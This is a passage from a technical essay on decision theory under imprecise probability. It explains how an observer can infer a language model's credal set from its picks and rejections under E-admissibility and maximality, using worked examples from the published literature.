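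An observer can learn more from picks by assuming a rule for how the system chooses among retained options. Levi allows, but doesn't require, an agent to apply a second criterion here, such as taking the option with the highest minimum expected utility. An agent that does this takes the ticket over a sure *c* only if *l* is at least *c*, and the sure payment only if *l* is at most *c*. If it takes the ticket over 0.4 and a sure 0.6 over the ticket, then *l* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The observer can bound *u* in the same way with tickets on non-arrival. These bounds depend on the assumed criterion. If the agent instead takes the option with the highest maximum expected utility, the same two picks put *u* between 0.4 and 0.6 and leave *l* anywhere from 0 to *u*.

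### What a rejection implies

An observer who doesn't assume a second criterion needs rejections to limit the width of the credal set. If the system rejects a sure 0.4 when it could have the ticket, and rejects the ticket when it could have a sure 0.6, its whole credal set lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Picking one option doesn't establish that the system rejects the other, so the observer needs other evidence, such as the system's answer when asked which options it would refuse.

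An agent that rejects an option from one menu also rejects it from any larger menu that contains the first, because adding competitors can't make the option best under any function in the credal set. For example, a system that rejects a sure 0.4 in favour of the ticket also rejects the 0.4 on every longer menu that includes the ticket. But an agent may reject from a larger menu an option it retained on a smaller one. In Levi's example, the agent may decline when it faces either bet alone, but not when both are on the menu.

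If a credal set fits a list of rejections, so does every non-empty subset of it. Rejections therefore leave a largest possible credal set. Each pick requires the set to contain at least one probability function that makes the chosen option optimal. Suppose that, in addition to the two rejections above, an observer sees the system take the ticket over a sure 0.5. Then *l* is above 0.4, and *u* is at least 0.5 but below 0.6. A credal set containing only 0.55 fits these data, and so does the interval from 0.41 to 0.59.

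An observer can test whether any credal set fits a mixture of picks and rejections by first finding the largest set that the rejections allow. For every pick, this set must contain a probability function that makes the picked option best. Testing the largest set is enough because every other set that the rejections allow is a subset of it.

### Computing the largest credal set

Decadt and colleagues show how to find the largest set from any finite list of rejections. They divide the options on each menu into two groups, *V* and *W*. The agent definitely rejects every option in *W*, while the options in *V* are those it may retain. A probability function *p* belongs to the largest set if and only if, on each menu,

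for every *w* in *W*, there is some *v* in *V* such that E*ₚ*(*v*) > E*ₚ*(*w*)

where E*ₚ* is expected utility under *p*. The inequality is strict because a tie for the best option would make *w* E-admissible. The better option always comes from *V* because no option in *W* can be the best on its menu.

If *V* contains one option, each rejection gives a single linear inequality, as a precise agent's choices do. If *V* contains several options, the observer knows that one of them beats *w*, but not which, and the answer may differ between probability functions. The largest set is then a union of polytopes, one for each way of matching every rejected option with an option in *V* that beats it.

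In the example that Decadt and colleagues work through, there are three possible outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃. Each option is a list of its utilities in the three outcomes. One menu has these options:

- *v*₁ = (−1, 2, −2)
- *v*₂ = (−2, 2, −1)
- *v*₃ = (0, 3, −11)
- *v*₄ = (0, −7, −1)

The agent rejects *v*₂, *v*₃ and *v*₄. Another menu contains *v*₁, *v*₅ = (2, 5, −9) and *v*₆ = (0, −2, −1), and the agent rejects *v*₁.

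Subtracting *v*₂ from *v*₁ gives (1, 0, −1), so *v*₁ has the higher expected utility when *p*₁ > *p*₃. Subtracting *v*₃ from *v*₁ gives (−1, −1, 9), so *v*₁ beats *v*₃ when 9*p*₃ is greater than *p*₁ + *p*₂. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this means that *p*₃ > 0.1. The same calculation for *v*₄ gives *p*₂ > 0.1. On the other menu, *v*₅ beats *v*₁ when *p*₃ < 0.3, and *v*₆ beats it when *p*₂ < 0.2. Only one of them has to beat it, so the largest set contains every probability function that satisfies these conditions:

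- *p*₁ > *p*₃
- *p*₂ > 0.1 and *p*₃ > 0.1
- *p*₃ < 0.3 or *p*₂ < 0.2

Because of the "or", this set is not convex, meaning that it does not contain every weighted average of its members. The function (0.31, 0.4, 0.29) belongs to the set because its *p*₃ is below 0.3, and (0.43, 0.15, 0.42) belongs because its *p*₂ is below 0.2. Their average is (0.37, 0.275, 0.355), which satisfies neither condition.

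Suppose the agent now faces a new menu:

- *w*₁ = (1, −3, 1)
- *w*₂ = (1, 1, −2)
- *w*₃ = (0, 0, 0)

The expected utilities are 1 − 4*p*₂ for *w*₁, 1 − 3*p*₃ for *w*₂ and 0 for *w*₃. If *p*₃ is below 0.3, *w*₂ is worth more than 0.1, and if *p*₂ is below 0.2, *w*₁ is worth more than 0.2. At least one of these conditions holds throughout the largest set, so *w*₃ is never best and the agent must reject it. The earlier rejections don't exclude the other two options, since *w*₁ is best under (0.6, 0.15, 0.25) and *w*₂ is best under (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The paper's answer is *w*₁ and *w*₃, but this is evidently a misprint, because its argument leaves *w*₁ and *w*₂.

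Levi requires an agent's credal set to be convex, so the agent's set can't contain both (0.31, 0.4, 0.29) and (0.43, 0.15, 0.42), because their average, (0.37, 0.275, 0.355), is not in the largest set. Whichever convex set the agent has, it lies inside the largest set, so the agent rejects *w*₃. An observer who made the largest set convex by adding the missing averages would wrongly conclude that *w*₃ is permissible, since under this average *w*₁ is worth −0.1 and *w*₂ is worth −0.065.

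Decadt and colleagues provide an algorithm for problems too large to solve by hand. To test whether the known rejections rule out an option on a new menu, it searches the polytopes one by one for a probability function that makes the option best. Each search is a linear program that only needs to find a feasible solution. The algorithm stops as soon as it finds such a function, because at least one compatible credal set permits the option. If no polytope contains one, the agent must reject the option whichever compatible credal set it has.

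Linear programs can't directly handle strict inequalities such as *p*₁ > *p*₃. The algorithm therefore drops the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, and requires *p*₁ − *p*₃ to be at least 1. Multiplying all the probabilities by a large enough number makes any positive difference at least 1, so this change loses no solutions. Dividing the results by their sum turns them back into probabilities.

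The observer can also use the algorithm to check whether the rejections are consistent, by running it on a menu whose only option is worth 0 in every outcome. That option is best under every probability function, so the algorithm excludes it only if the largest set is empty.

The example requires only two polytopes, because *v*₁ is the only rejected option that more than one rival might have beaten. But with ten rejected options and three possible rivals for each, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 polytopes to search. An observer can avoid searching so many by using menus with two options, since a rejection then leaves only one possible rival. Earlier algorithms essentially handled only comparisons of this kind.

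If a precise agent made the same rejections, its identified set would be the largest set, because its probability function could be any member of that set and no other. For an imprecise agent, the identified set is the collection of all non-empty credal sets contained in the largest set. This collection includes sets with only one member, which represent precise agents, so rejections alone can never show that an agent is imprecise. To show that, an observer needs evidence about which options the agent retains, such as Levi's agent declining each bet when the bets are offered on separate menus.

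### Which credal sets an observer can tell apart

A system's complete choice function specifies which options it retains on every possible menu. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that an observer who knows this function and the system's utility, which must be the same in every state, can determine the credal set exactly. For any two different credal sets, there is a finite menu on which E-admissibility permits different options.

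Their proof constructs a menu for each probability function. For a probability of arrival of 0.4, the menu has a ticket that pays 1 if the shipment arrives, a ticket that pays 2/3 if it doesn't, and a sure 0.4. At a probability of exactly 0.4, all three options are worth 0.4. At any higher probability the ticket on arrival is worth more than 0.4, and at any lower one the ticket on non-arrival is. The system therefore retains the sure payment if and only if its credal set contains 0.4. With more states, the menu has a ticket for each state, and its payoff is larger the less probable the state. Any other function must give some state a higher probability, which makes the ticket on that state better than the sure payment. (States with zero probability need a slightly different ticket.)

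If the system picks the sure payment from this menu, the observer knows that 0.4 is in the credal set. But the menu gives information about only one of infinitely many probabilities, so a slightly larger sure payment is more useful when data are finite. Raising the payment to 0.41 makes it the best option for every probability from 0.385 to 0.41, so if the system rejects it, the observer can exclude that entire range. With enough menus of this kind, the observer could approximate the credal set as closely as desired but could not identify it exactly.

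Some credal sets can be distinguished only by menus with at least three options. Suppose one system's credal set contains only 0.3 and 0.7, and another's contains every probability from 0.3 to 0.7. On a two-option menu, the difference between the options' expected utilities is linear in the probability of arrival. So if one option is at least as good as the other at some probability between 0.3 and 0.7, it is also at least as good at 0.3 or at 0.7. Both systems therefore retain the same options on every two-option menu.

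A menu with a ticket on arrival, a ticket on non-arrival and a sure 0.6 distinguishes the two systems. The system with only the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 rejects the sure payment, because the ticket on non-arrival is worth 0.7 when the probability of arrival is 0.3, and the ticket on arrival is worth 0.7 when it is 0.7. The system with the whole interval retains the sure payment, because both tickets are worth only 0.5 when the probability is 0.5. If an observer knew that a system rejected the sure 0.6, and saw it take each ticket in some runs, no convex credal set would fit, because the set would have to contain a probability below 0.4 and one above 0.6 but none from 0.4 to 0.6.

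Levi requires convexity because he thinks an agent torn between two probability functions should treat every weighted average of them as a possible way to resolve the conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, it is unclear why weighted averages, and only those, should count as possible resolutions.

Seidenfeld and colleagues object with a medical example. Two experts agree that a patient's allergy has nothing to do with the weather. One expert gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunshine a probability of 0.2, while the other gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Treatment 1 has a utility of 1 if the patient isn't allergic and 0 otherwise, and treatment 2 has the reverse. The weather plan uses treatment 2 if it is sunny and treatment 1 if it is cloudy, for a fee of 0.01. The expected utilities are:

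| Probability function | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Weather plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with 0.4 for the allergy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Expert with 0.6 for the allergy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Equal average of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would choose the weather plan, but it is best under their average. One expert gives both the allergy and sunshine a higher probability than the other does, so averaging makes sunshine look like evidence of the allergy. The average gives the allergy a probability of 0.5 overall and 0.56 if it is sunny. A convex credal set that contains both opinions therefore permits an agent to pay for information that both experts consider irrelevant.

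This is a good reason not to assume convexity when analyzing an AI system's choices. In *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, Levi (2007) still accepts convexity but postpones his answer to these objections. An observer who has only two-option menus doesn't need to settle the dispute, because adding the averages to the set doesn't change which options are permitted. E-admissibility and maximality also permit the same options on these menus, so an observer needs menus of three or more options to tell the two rules apart.

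## How maximality changes the identified set

When a menu has three or more options, an option can be worse than some rival under every probability function in a credal set, even though no single rival is better under all of them. This is why the two rules disagreed about the sure 0.45 in the earlier example, where the other options were tickets on the shipment's arrival and non-arrival and the credal set ran from 0.4 to 0.6.

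*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes maximality as allowing a different function to support an option against each rival, whereas E-admissibility requires a single function to support it against all rivals. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal.

### Walley's case for maximality

The argument for maximality, which Troffaes credits to the statistician Peter Walley, starts from the premise that an agent clearly prefers option *g* to option *f* if it would pay something to have *g* instead. In the example, the agent would not pay to exchange the sure 0.45 for the ticket on arrival, because the exchange already loses 0.05 if arrival has a probability of 0.4. Nor would it pay to exchange the sure 0.45 for the ticket on non-arrival, which is worth only 0.4 if arrival has a probability of 0.6. The agent prefers nothing on the menu to the sure payment, so it has no reason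 to reject that payment.

Seamus Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* describes a credal set as a committee with one member for each probability function. Maximality rejects an option only if every member prefers the same alternative to it, while E-admissibility rejects it if every member prefers some alternative, even if they prefer different ones.

Pairwise preferences are also central to Walley's wider theory. In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, Walley (1999) ranks eight kinds of uncertainty model by generality, with incomplete preference orderings at the top. In one of his examples, someone judges that a football match is at least as likely to end in a win as a draw, at least as likely to end in a draw as a loss, and no more likely than not to end in a win. These judgements put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2 and the probability of a draw between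 1/4 and 1/2. The two intervals alone would allow a draw to be more probable than a win, but a preference between a ticket on a win and a ticket on a draw records the comparison directly.

### Weaker picks, stronger rejections

Maximality permits every option that E-admissibility permits, and sometimes more, so a pick is weaker evidence under maximality. Any credal set that could explain the pick under E-admissibility could also explain it under maximality, and so could some others. A rejection is stronger evidence under maximality, because it requires a single rival to be better under every probability function in the credal set. E-admissibility would also exclude the option in that case, but some credal sets that could explain the rejection under E-admissibility can't explain it under maximality.

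The menu with two opposite tickets shows both effects. Let *l* and *u* be the lowest and highest probabilities of arrival in the credal set, and suppose the sure payment is either 0.6 or 0.45:

| Observation | Implication under E-admissibility | Implication under maximality |
|---|---|---|
| The system picks the sure 0.6 | The set contains a probability from 0.4 to 0.6 | *l* ≤ 0.6 and *u* ≥ 0.4 |
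| The system rejects the sure 0.6 | The set contains no probability from 0.4 to 0.6 | *l* > 0.6 or *u* < 0.4 |
| The system picks the sure 0.45 | No credal set fits | *l* ≤ 0.45 and *u* ≥ 0.55 |
| The system rejects the sure 0.45 | None | *l* > 0.45 or *u* < 0.55 |

For instance, an agent whose credal set contains only 0.3 and 0.7 rejects the sure 0.6 under E-admissibility but keeps it under maximality, because each ticket is worth only 0.3 under one of the two functions.

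Maximality is very hard to refute from picks alone, because almost any list of picks fits some credal set. As with E-admissibility, enlarging a credal set never removes an option from the permitted ones, so the observer only needs to test the set of all probability functions. Under maximality, that set rules out an option only if a single other option does better in every state.

### Decadt's rejections under maximality

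The rejections that Decadt and colleagues analysed under E-admissibility lead to a different identified set under maximality. On the first menu, the agent rejects *v*₂, *v*₃ and *v*₄ and can retain only *v*₁. On the second, it rejects *v*₁ and may retain *v*₅ or *v*₆.

Maximality requires that for each rejected option, a single rival is better under every function in the credal set. On the first menu, *v*₁ must be better than each of the other options throughout the set. If *v*₃ were better than *v*₂ throughout, for instance, then any option better than *v*₃ throughout would also be better than *v*₂, and this chain has to end at *v*₁, the only option the agent retains. So every function must satisfy *p*₁ > *p*₃, *p*₂ > 0.1 and *p*₃ > 0.1, the same constraints as under E-admissibility.

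The second menu is where the rules part. *v*₅ is better than *v*₁ when *p*₃ < 0.3, and *v*₆ is better than *v*₁ when *p*₂ < 0.2. Under E-admissibility, each function in the credal set has to satisfy one of these conditions, and different functions may satisfy different ones. Under maximality, all the functions must satisfy the same one. The credal set therefore lies wholly inside one of two regions:

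- *p*₁ > *p*₃, *p*₂ > 0.1 and 0.1 < *p*₃ < 0.3
- *p*₁ > *p*₃, 0.1 < *p*₂ < 0.2 and *p*₃ > 0.1

The regions overlap, and a set inside the overlap satisfies both descriptions. But no compatible set can contain both (0.31, 0.4, 0.29) and (0.43, 0.15, 0.42), because an agent with both functions would retain *v*₁. Under the first function, *v*₁ is worth 1 more than *v*₆, and under the second it is worth 1.2 more than *v*₅.

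As a result, there is no single largest compatible credal set. Each region is compatible, but their union is not. An observer who reported only bounds on each outcome's probability would miss this, since under both rules *p*₂ can lie between 0.1 and 0.8 and *p*₃ between 0.1 and 0.45. But under maximality, if any function in the set gives the third outcome a probability of 0.3 or more, every function in the set must give the second outcome a probability below 0.2.

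Requiring the credal set to be convex, as Levi does, doesn't remove the difference. The set of all weighted averages of (0.55, 0.25, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.15, 0.35) is convex, and each member has *p*₃ < 0.3 or *p*₂ < 0.2, so the set explains the rejections under E-admissibility. It can't explain them under maximality, because *v*₁ is better than *v*₆ at one endpoint and better than *v*₅ at the other.

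Maximality is the more permissive rule on any one menu, but combining these rejections with picks can refute it without refuting E-admissibility. Suppose the system also picks a ticket on the second outcome over a sure 0.5 and, on another menu, a ticket on the third outcome over a sure 0.4. The credal set must then contain a function with *p*₂ ≥ 0.5 and one with *p*₃ ≥ 0.4. E-admissibility allows this, for instance with (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.43, 0.15, 0.42). Maximality doesn't, because the first region has no function with *p*₃ ≥ 0.4 and the second has none with *p*₂ ≥ 0.5.

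Maximality also changes the computation. Under E-admissibility, the observer can search the whole union of polytopes for a function that explains each pick. Under maximality, a single polytope must contain the functions for all the picks, though the function can differ from one comparison to the next. Each comparison is still a linear program, and there can be as many polytopes to check as before.

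Some predictions still hold under maximality. On the new menu with *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, *w*₂ is better than *w*₃ throughout the first region and *w*₁ is better than *w*₃ throughout the second, so the agent must reject *w*₃ whichever region contains its credal set.

### When the system takes the sure 0.45

An observer who sees only picks can best separate the rules with the menu of two opposite tickets and a sure 0.45. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use a version with a sure 0.4 in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Their credal set runs from 0.25 to 0.75, so E-admissibility permits only the tickets, while maximality permits all three options.

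Suppose a system takes the sure 0.45. The better ticket is always worth at least 0.5, so a precise agent would never make this choice, and E-admissibility rules it out for any credal set.

Under maximality, the observer compares the sure payment with each ticket separately. For the payment to be permissible against the ticket on arrival, the credal set must contain a function that gives arrival a probability of at most 0.45. The comparison with the ticket on non-arrival requires another function that gives non-arrival at most 0.45, and therefore arrival at least 0.55. Hence *l* ≤ 0.45 and *u* ≥ 0.55, so the credal set is at least 0.1 wide.

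A system that takes a sure payment *c* below 0.5 from this menu has a credal set at least 1 − 2*c* wide, so accepting a lower payment implies a larger minimum width. Taking a sure 0.3, for example, implies a width of at least 0.4. The system's choices still can't put an upper limit on the width.

Levi's agent revealed the same bounds by declining two opposite bets on separate menus, which both maximality and E-admissibility allow. If both bets are on the same menu, declining them reveals the same bounds under maximality, but E-admissibility rules out declining.

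The argument against the precise model treats payoffs as utilities, but a risk-averse agent with a precise credence might well take the sure 0.45. With square-root utility, 0.45 units have a utility of about 0.67, which is more than the expected utility of either ticket at a credence of 0.5. The observer can avoid this problem by replacing the sure payment with a ticket that wins the same prize as the other tickets on 45 of the lottery wheel's 100 sectors.

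Mistakes could also explain why a system takes the sure payment. Suppose the logistic curve extends to three options, so that the system takes each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of *λ* times its value. With a credence of 0.5 and a noise parameter *λ* of 10, a precise system would take the sure 0.45 in about 23 per cent of runs. Lowering the payment to 0.3 would cut that to about 6 per cent. If the system takes the sure payment in more than half of many runs, noise that makes better options more likely can't explain it, because at least one ticket is always better than the sure payment.

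Even then, the pick doesn't show that the system follows maximality, since a system following the maxmin rule could make the same pick. The bounds on *l* and *u* hold under either rule, because every option the maxmin rule picks is also maximal.

### Why pairs of options settle everything

Under maximality, an agent retains an option on a long menu if and only if it would retain the option against each rival on a menu of two. De Bock proved that, among choice functions that satisfy certain general conditions, those determined by pairwise choices in this way are exactly the ones that follow maximality for some credal set. The conditions come from interpreting a rejection as a conviction that some other option on the menu is better by a positive amount, though the agent may not know which option or by how much.

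If we replace the pairwise condition with one about mixtures of options, the same general conditions characterise E-admissibility. Choices that satisfy both the pairwise and the mixture conditions must come from a precise agent. So maximality and E-admissibility disagree on at least one finite menu unless the credal set contains only one function.

By De Bock's theorem, under maximality an observer learns exactly the same thing from seeing *f* picked from a menu with *g* and *h* as from seeing *f* picked over *g* and over *h* on separate menus. Long menus save time but, unlike under E-admissibility, add no information. The theorem also provides a test of maximality, which a system fails if it retains the sure 0.45 against each ticket separately but rejects it when both tickets are on the menu.

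The second consequence is that choices under maximality can't reveal gaps in a credal set. On two-option menus, an agent whose credal set contains only 0.3 and 0.7 retains the same options as one whose set also contains every value in between. Pairwise choices determine all the others under maximality, so these agents retain the same options on every menu, including the one with a sure 0.6 that distinguishes them under E-admissibility. An observer can therefore recover at most the convex hull of the credal set under maximality, which is the set of all weighted averages of its members.

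Maximality does not avoid the dispute over convexity, because it has the same consequence that made convexity objectionable in the medical example from Seidenfeld and colleagues. There is no treatment that both experts consider better than the weather plan, so maximality permits the agent to pay for information that both consider irrelevant. Under E-admissibility the agent could avoid this by leaving the averages out of its credal set, but under maximality leaving them out makes no difference.

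Schervish and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons can also miss differences between convex sets. Their example has three states and a credal set that contains the functions with *p*₁ ≤ 1/3 and *p*₂ ≤ 2*p*₁, minus the part of the edge *p*₂ = 2*p*₁ where *p*₁ ≤ 0.2. The menu has a sure 0.2, a ticket that pays 1 in the first state, and an option *g* with payoffs (−1.8, 1.2, 0.2). The expected utility of *g* is

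0.2 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂

so *g* is at least as good as the sure 0.2 when *p*₂ ≥ 2*p*₁, and at least as good as the ticket when *p*₂ ≥ 3*p*₁ − 0.2. Some functions in the credal set meet the first condition and others meet the second, so maximality permits *g*. Only functions on the missing part of the edge meet both, so E-admissibility excludes it. If the set also contained the single function (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), all three options would tie at 0.2 under that function and E-admissibility would permit *g*. Maximality makes the same choices for both sets from every menu. Since the example turns on exact ties at the edge of a set, it matters much less in practice than the inability to detect gaps.

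### When the two rules agree

The two rules always permit the same choices from a two-option menu, because each option is compared with only one other. An observer who uses only such menus therefore gets the same identified set under either rule.

On longer menus, the rules agree if the agent's credal set is closed (it includes its edges) and convex, and the agent can also choose any random mixture of the options. Schervish and colleagues attribute this result to Walley. They also prove that if an option isn't best under any function in a closed convex credal set, then some mixture of the options that are best under at least one function in the set is better than that option under every function in the set. When that mixture is on the menu, maximality also rejects the option.

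The convex set from the discussion of Decadt's data illustrates this. On the line between (0.55, 0.25, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.15, 0.35), neither *v*₅ nor *v*₆ is always better than *v*₁. But a lottery that yields *v*₅ with probability 1/4 and *v*₆ with probability 3/4 is worth 0.0625 more than *v*₁ at both ends of the line, and therefore everywhere along it. An agent that could choose this lottery would reject *v*₁ under either rule.

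For maximality and E-admissibility to be sure to agree, the credal set has to be convex as well as the menu. If an agent's set contains only 0.3 and 0.7, any mixture of the tickets on arrival and non-arrival is worth at most 0.5 under one of the two probability functions. Offering mixtures therefore doesn't make maximality reject a sure 0.6, although E-admissibility still excludes it. Schervish and colleagues' option *g* shows that it also matters whether the credal set includes its edges, because maximality permits *g* even if the agent can choose any mixture of the other two options. However, Schervish and colleagues extend the agreement to convex credal sets that include none of their edges, provided that the menu consists of finitely many options and their mixtures.

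### Options that are worse than a mixture

When mixtures aren't on the menu, maximality can permit an option that is worse than a mixture of its rivals. Troffaes illustrates this objection with a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. One option pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays a sure 2.35. Maximality permits the sure payment. But an agent who chose the first option with a probability of 20 per cent and the second with a probability of 80 per cent would have a higher expected payoff, 2.4, whether the coin landed heads or tails. E-admissibility never permits an option that is worse than a mixture in this way.

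Seamus Bradley replies that when an agent has to choose from a given menu, it is odd to fault an option because something outside the menu would be better. He thinks E-admissibility has the stranger consequence, because it violates the principle that if steak is acceptable from steak and fish, and also from steak and chicken, it is acceptable when all three are available. Under E-admissibility, an agent may decline each of two opposite bets when they are offered separately, but may not decline both when it can take either one. A defender of E-admissibility can answer that declining was best under a different probability function in each separate case, and no function makes it best on the longer menu.

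Bradley admits that maximality permits too much. Consider an agent choosing between two bets on a coin of completely unknown bias. The first pays 1 pound if the next toss lands heads. The second pays slightly over 1 pound if the next ten tosses all land heads, and a tiny amount otherwise. Maximality permits the second bet, and so does E-admissibility, because the second bet is best if the coin can never land heads. Bradley concludes that a rational agent should reject whatever maximality rejects, but that some of the options it permits are unreasonable.

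Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether the agent can randomise. An agent that can toss a fair coin before choosing a ticket effectively has the mixture on its menu, and maximality then rules out the sure 0.45. A language model's answers are often partly random, but it is unclear whether the model can choose to randomise.

An observer can avoid the question by adding a fourth option, a fair coin toss that decides which ticket the system receives. If the system believes that the coin is fair, this option is worth 0.5 under every probability function, so maximality now excludes the sure 0.45. A system that takes the sure payment from the original menu but consistently refuses it once the coin is available behaves as maximality requires. If it keeps taking the sure payment, and mistakes can't explain why, its choices fit neither rule.

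## What an unchosen option reveals

Suppose an observer offers a system the ticket on the shipment's arrival against each of four sure payments in turn. The system picks the ticket over payments of 0.3 and 0.45, but picks payments of 0.5 and 0.7 over the ticket. If it is a precise agent, its credence is between 0.45 and 0.5. If it follows E-admissibility, the picks show only that the highest probability in its credal set, *u*, is at least 0.45 and that the lowest, *l*, is at most 0.5. Maximality gives the same result because every menu has two options.

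If the system rejected all four options it passed over, its whole credal set must lie strictly between 0.45 and 0.5. If the observer codes those options only as unchosen, the set could run from 0 to 1. For a precise agent, the coding affects only whether 0.45 and 0.5 remain possible. The observer can't tell which coding is right from one answer per menu, and so needs either another kind of evidence or a stronger assumption about how the system decides.

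### Asking what the system would refuse

The obvious remedy is to let the system name every option it would accept. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people select as many gift-card pairs as they liked from each of 50 menus. At the end, each person took home a pair from one randomly drawn menu. Those who took a pair they hadn't selected earlier lost some of their cash, and those who had selected the whole menu received a pair at random. On menus of three, people selected more than one pair 54 per cent of the time, so recording a single pick would have missed the other acceptable pairs.

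An observer can check a language model's answers for consistency even though the model has no money at stake. The observer asks the model in one context window which options it would refuse, and in many others asks it to pick from the same menu. If the model often picks options it said it would refuse, the observer shouldn't treat those claims as rejections. The observer can also add options to the menu and check whether the rejected options stay rejected, as E-admissibility and maximality require.

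Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, got similar information from choices. On each of 21 menus, subjects could choose an urn with a known number of winning balls, choose an urn with an unknown number, or let a fair random device decide between them. The prize was 15 euros for either urn. Across the menus, the known urn went from 100 winning balls out of 100 down to none, in steps of five. If *w* is the known chance of winning and *p* is the subject's credence in winning from the other urn, the random device is worth (*p* + *w*)/2. This is the average of the other two options, so it can be best only if *p* equals *w*. An agent with a precise credence can therefore choose the random device on at most one menu.

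About half the subjects chose the device repeatedly. Under either E-admissibility or maximality, each such choice puts *w* between *l* and *u*, so someone who uses the device at 0.4 and again at 0.5 has a credal set at least 0.1 wide. Carelessness probably doesn't explain these choices, because hardly anyone used the device more than once when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn. The method probably misses some imprecision, as Cettolin and Riedl note, since people who can't rank the urns may still pick one. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), also considers another explanation, that subjects rank all the options but like to randomise. After a second experiment designed to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences, it still concludes that about half the subjects behave as a model of incomplete preferences predicts.

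An agent may also be unable to rank two options because its utility, rather than its beliefs, is unsettled. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found that 39 per cent of their subjects expressed incomplete preferences between gambles. The figure was about the same for people whose beliefs were certain and for gambles with known probabilities, so they attribute most of the incompleteness to imprecise tastes. This finding fits poorly with Cettolin and Riedl's result for sure payments, and the designs differ too much to say which is more typical. Either way, an observer who wants to learn about beliefs should use tickets that pay the same prize, as Cettolin and Riedl did with their urns, so that unsettled tastes can't explain the result.

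Another test, proposed by Danan and Ziegelmeyer and described in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), treats two options as incomparable whenever someone will pay a small price to postpone the choice. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) similarly uses a costly "I'm not choosing now" answer. A precise agent that expects to learn nothing in the meantime gains nothing by waiting. Cettolin and Riedl object that the test must also assume that agents who can't rank their options value keeping them open. The test suits language models badly, because a model shown the menu again in a fresh context has had no time to reflect.

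### Bonuses and repeated runs

If a precise system still doesn't pick an option after the observer adds a small bonus to it, the system rejects the option without the bonus. Suppose the system picks the ticket over a sure 0.45, and still picks it when the observer raises the payment to 0.46. A precise system must then have a credence of at least 0.46, so it rejects a sure 0.45. For an E-admissible system, the second pick shows only that *u* is at least 0.46, and the sure 0.45 may still be permissible under some other probability function in its credal set.

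A bonus is more useful here when the system does not respond to it as expected. Suppose the system picks the ticket over a sure 0.45. The observer then adds 0.1 to the ticket, payable whether or not the shipment arrives, and the system now takes the sure 0.45. The first pick requires *u* ≥ 0.45, and the second requires *l* + 0.1 ≤ 0.45, so the credal set is at least 0.1 wide. No precise agent that maximises expected utility without error could make both picks.

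Systems do make errors, however, and a reversal may be one of them. Suppose the system takes the ticket over a sure 0.5 in 60 per cent of runs. It might have a single credence and be noisy. With logistic noise and a noise parameter of 10, a credence of 0.54 produces this split. But the system might instead have a credal set from 0.35 to 0.65, permit both options, and happen to pick the ticket 60 per cent of the time. Adding bonuses to one option or the other separates these two explanations:

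| Bonus | Noise around a credence of 0.54 | Credal set from 0.35 to 0.65, fixed picking rate | Probability drawn afresh from 0.3 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on the ticket | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 on the ticket | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 on the sure payment | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.2 on the sure payment | 17% | 0% | 20% |

If the share of tickets stays level over a range of bonuses and then jumps to 0 or 100 per cent, arbitrary picking is the better explanation. The jumps show that the system responds to payoffs once one option is better under every function in its set. A level stretch alone isn't enough evidence, because a system with precise credences but very noisy choices also responds little to small bonuses.

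A gradual slope favours noise, but less decisively. The last column describes a system that permits every function from 0.3 to 0.8, draws one at random in each run with all values equally likely, and takes the better option under that function. This is one way of picking among permitted options, and most of its shares are close to those of the noisy precise system. With 100 runs per menu, the clearest difference is at a bonus of 0.2 on the ticket, where the noisy system would still take the sure payment about 8 times and the random-draw system never would. But this difference depends on the assumption that all values are equally likely, because a system that permitted every function from 0 to 1, and drew those near 0.54 more often, could match the noisy system's share at every bonus in the table.

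A more reliable test uses a menu on which beliefs about the shipment don't matter. Suppose one ticket wins on 50 sectors of the lottery wheel and another wins the same prize on 60. A system that picks arbitrarily only among permitted options always takes the second ticket. The noisy system, with the same noise parameter, takes the first in 27 per cent of runs. Cettolin and Riedl's comparison with sure payments follows the same logic. The test assumes that the system isn't noisier when it has to judge an uncertain event, which may be false, so an observer should make the wheel menus about as long and complicated as the others.

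Repeated runs can also support the conclusion that the system rejects an option it never chooses, but only if the observer assumes something about how it picks among permitted options. If it takes every permitted option in at least 5 per cent of runs, the chance that a given permitted option never appears in 60 runs is below 5 per cent. Without such an assumption, no number of runs can establish a rejection, because the system may always break ties in the same way, such as by taking the first option listed in the prompt. Shuffling the options prevents that rule from hiding a permitted option, but other tie-breaking rules could still do so.

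### Options the system overlooked

A system may also leave an option unpicked because it never considered it, a real possibility when a long prompt describes many options. Adding bonuses may not reveal this. Allen (2024), in *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility*, compares a model in which people maximise utility among only the options they consider with the standard model, in which they consider every option and their utilities vary at random. If the observed factors that raise an option's utility are bounded, the two models fit exactly the same data. So when a system turns down the sure payment in a few runs despite a modest bonus, the observer can't tell whether it overlooked the payment or considered it and assigned it very low utility in those runs.

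The observer can still decide how much overlooking to allow for. Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, study a population whose members may choose from different menus that the analyst can't see. They show that the decision rules compatible with the data form a polytope, which grows as the analyst assumes less about the menus.

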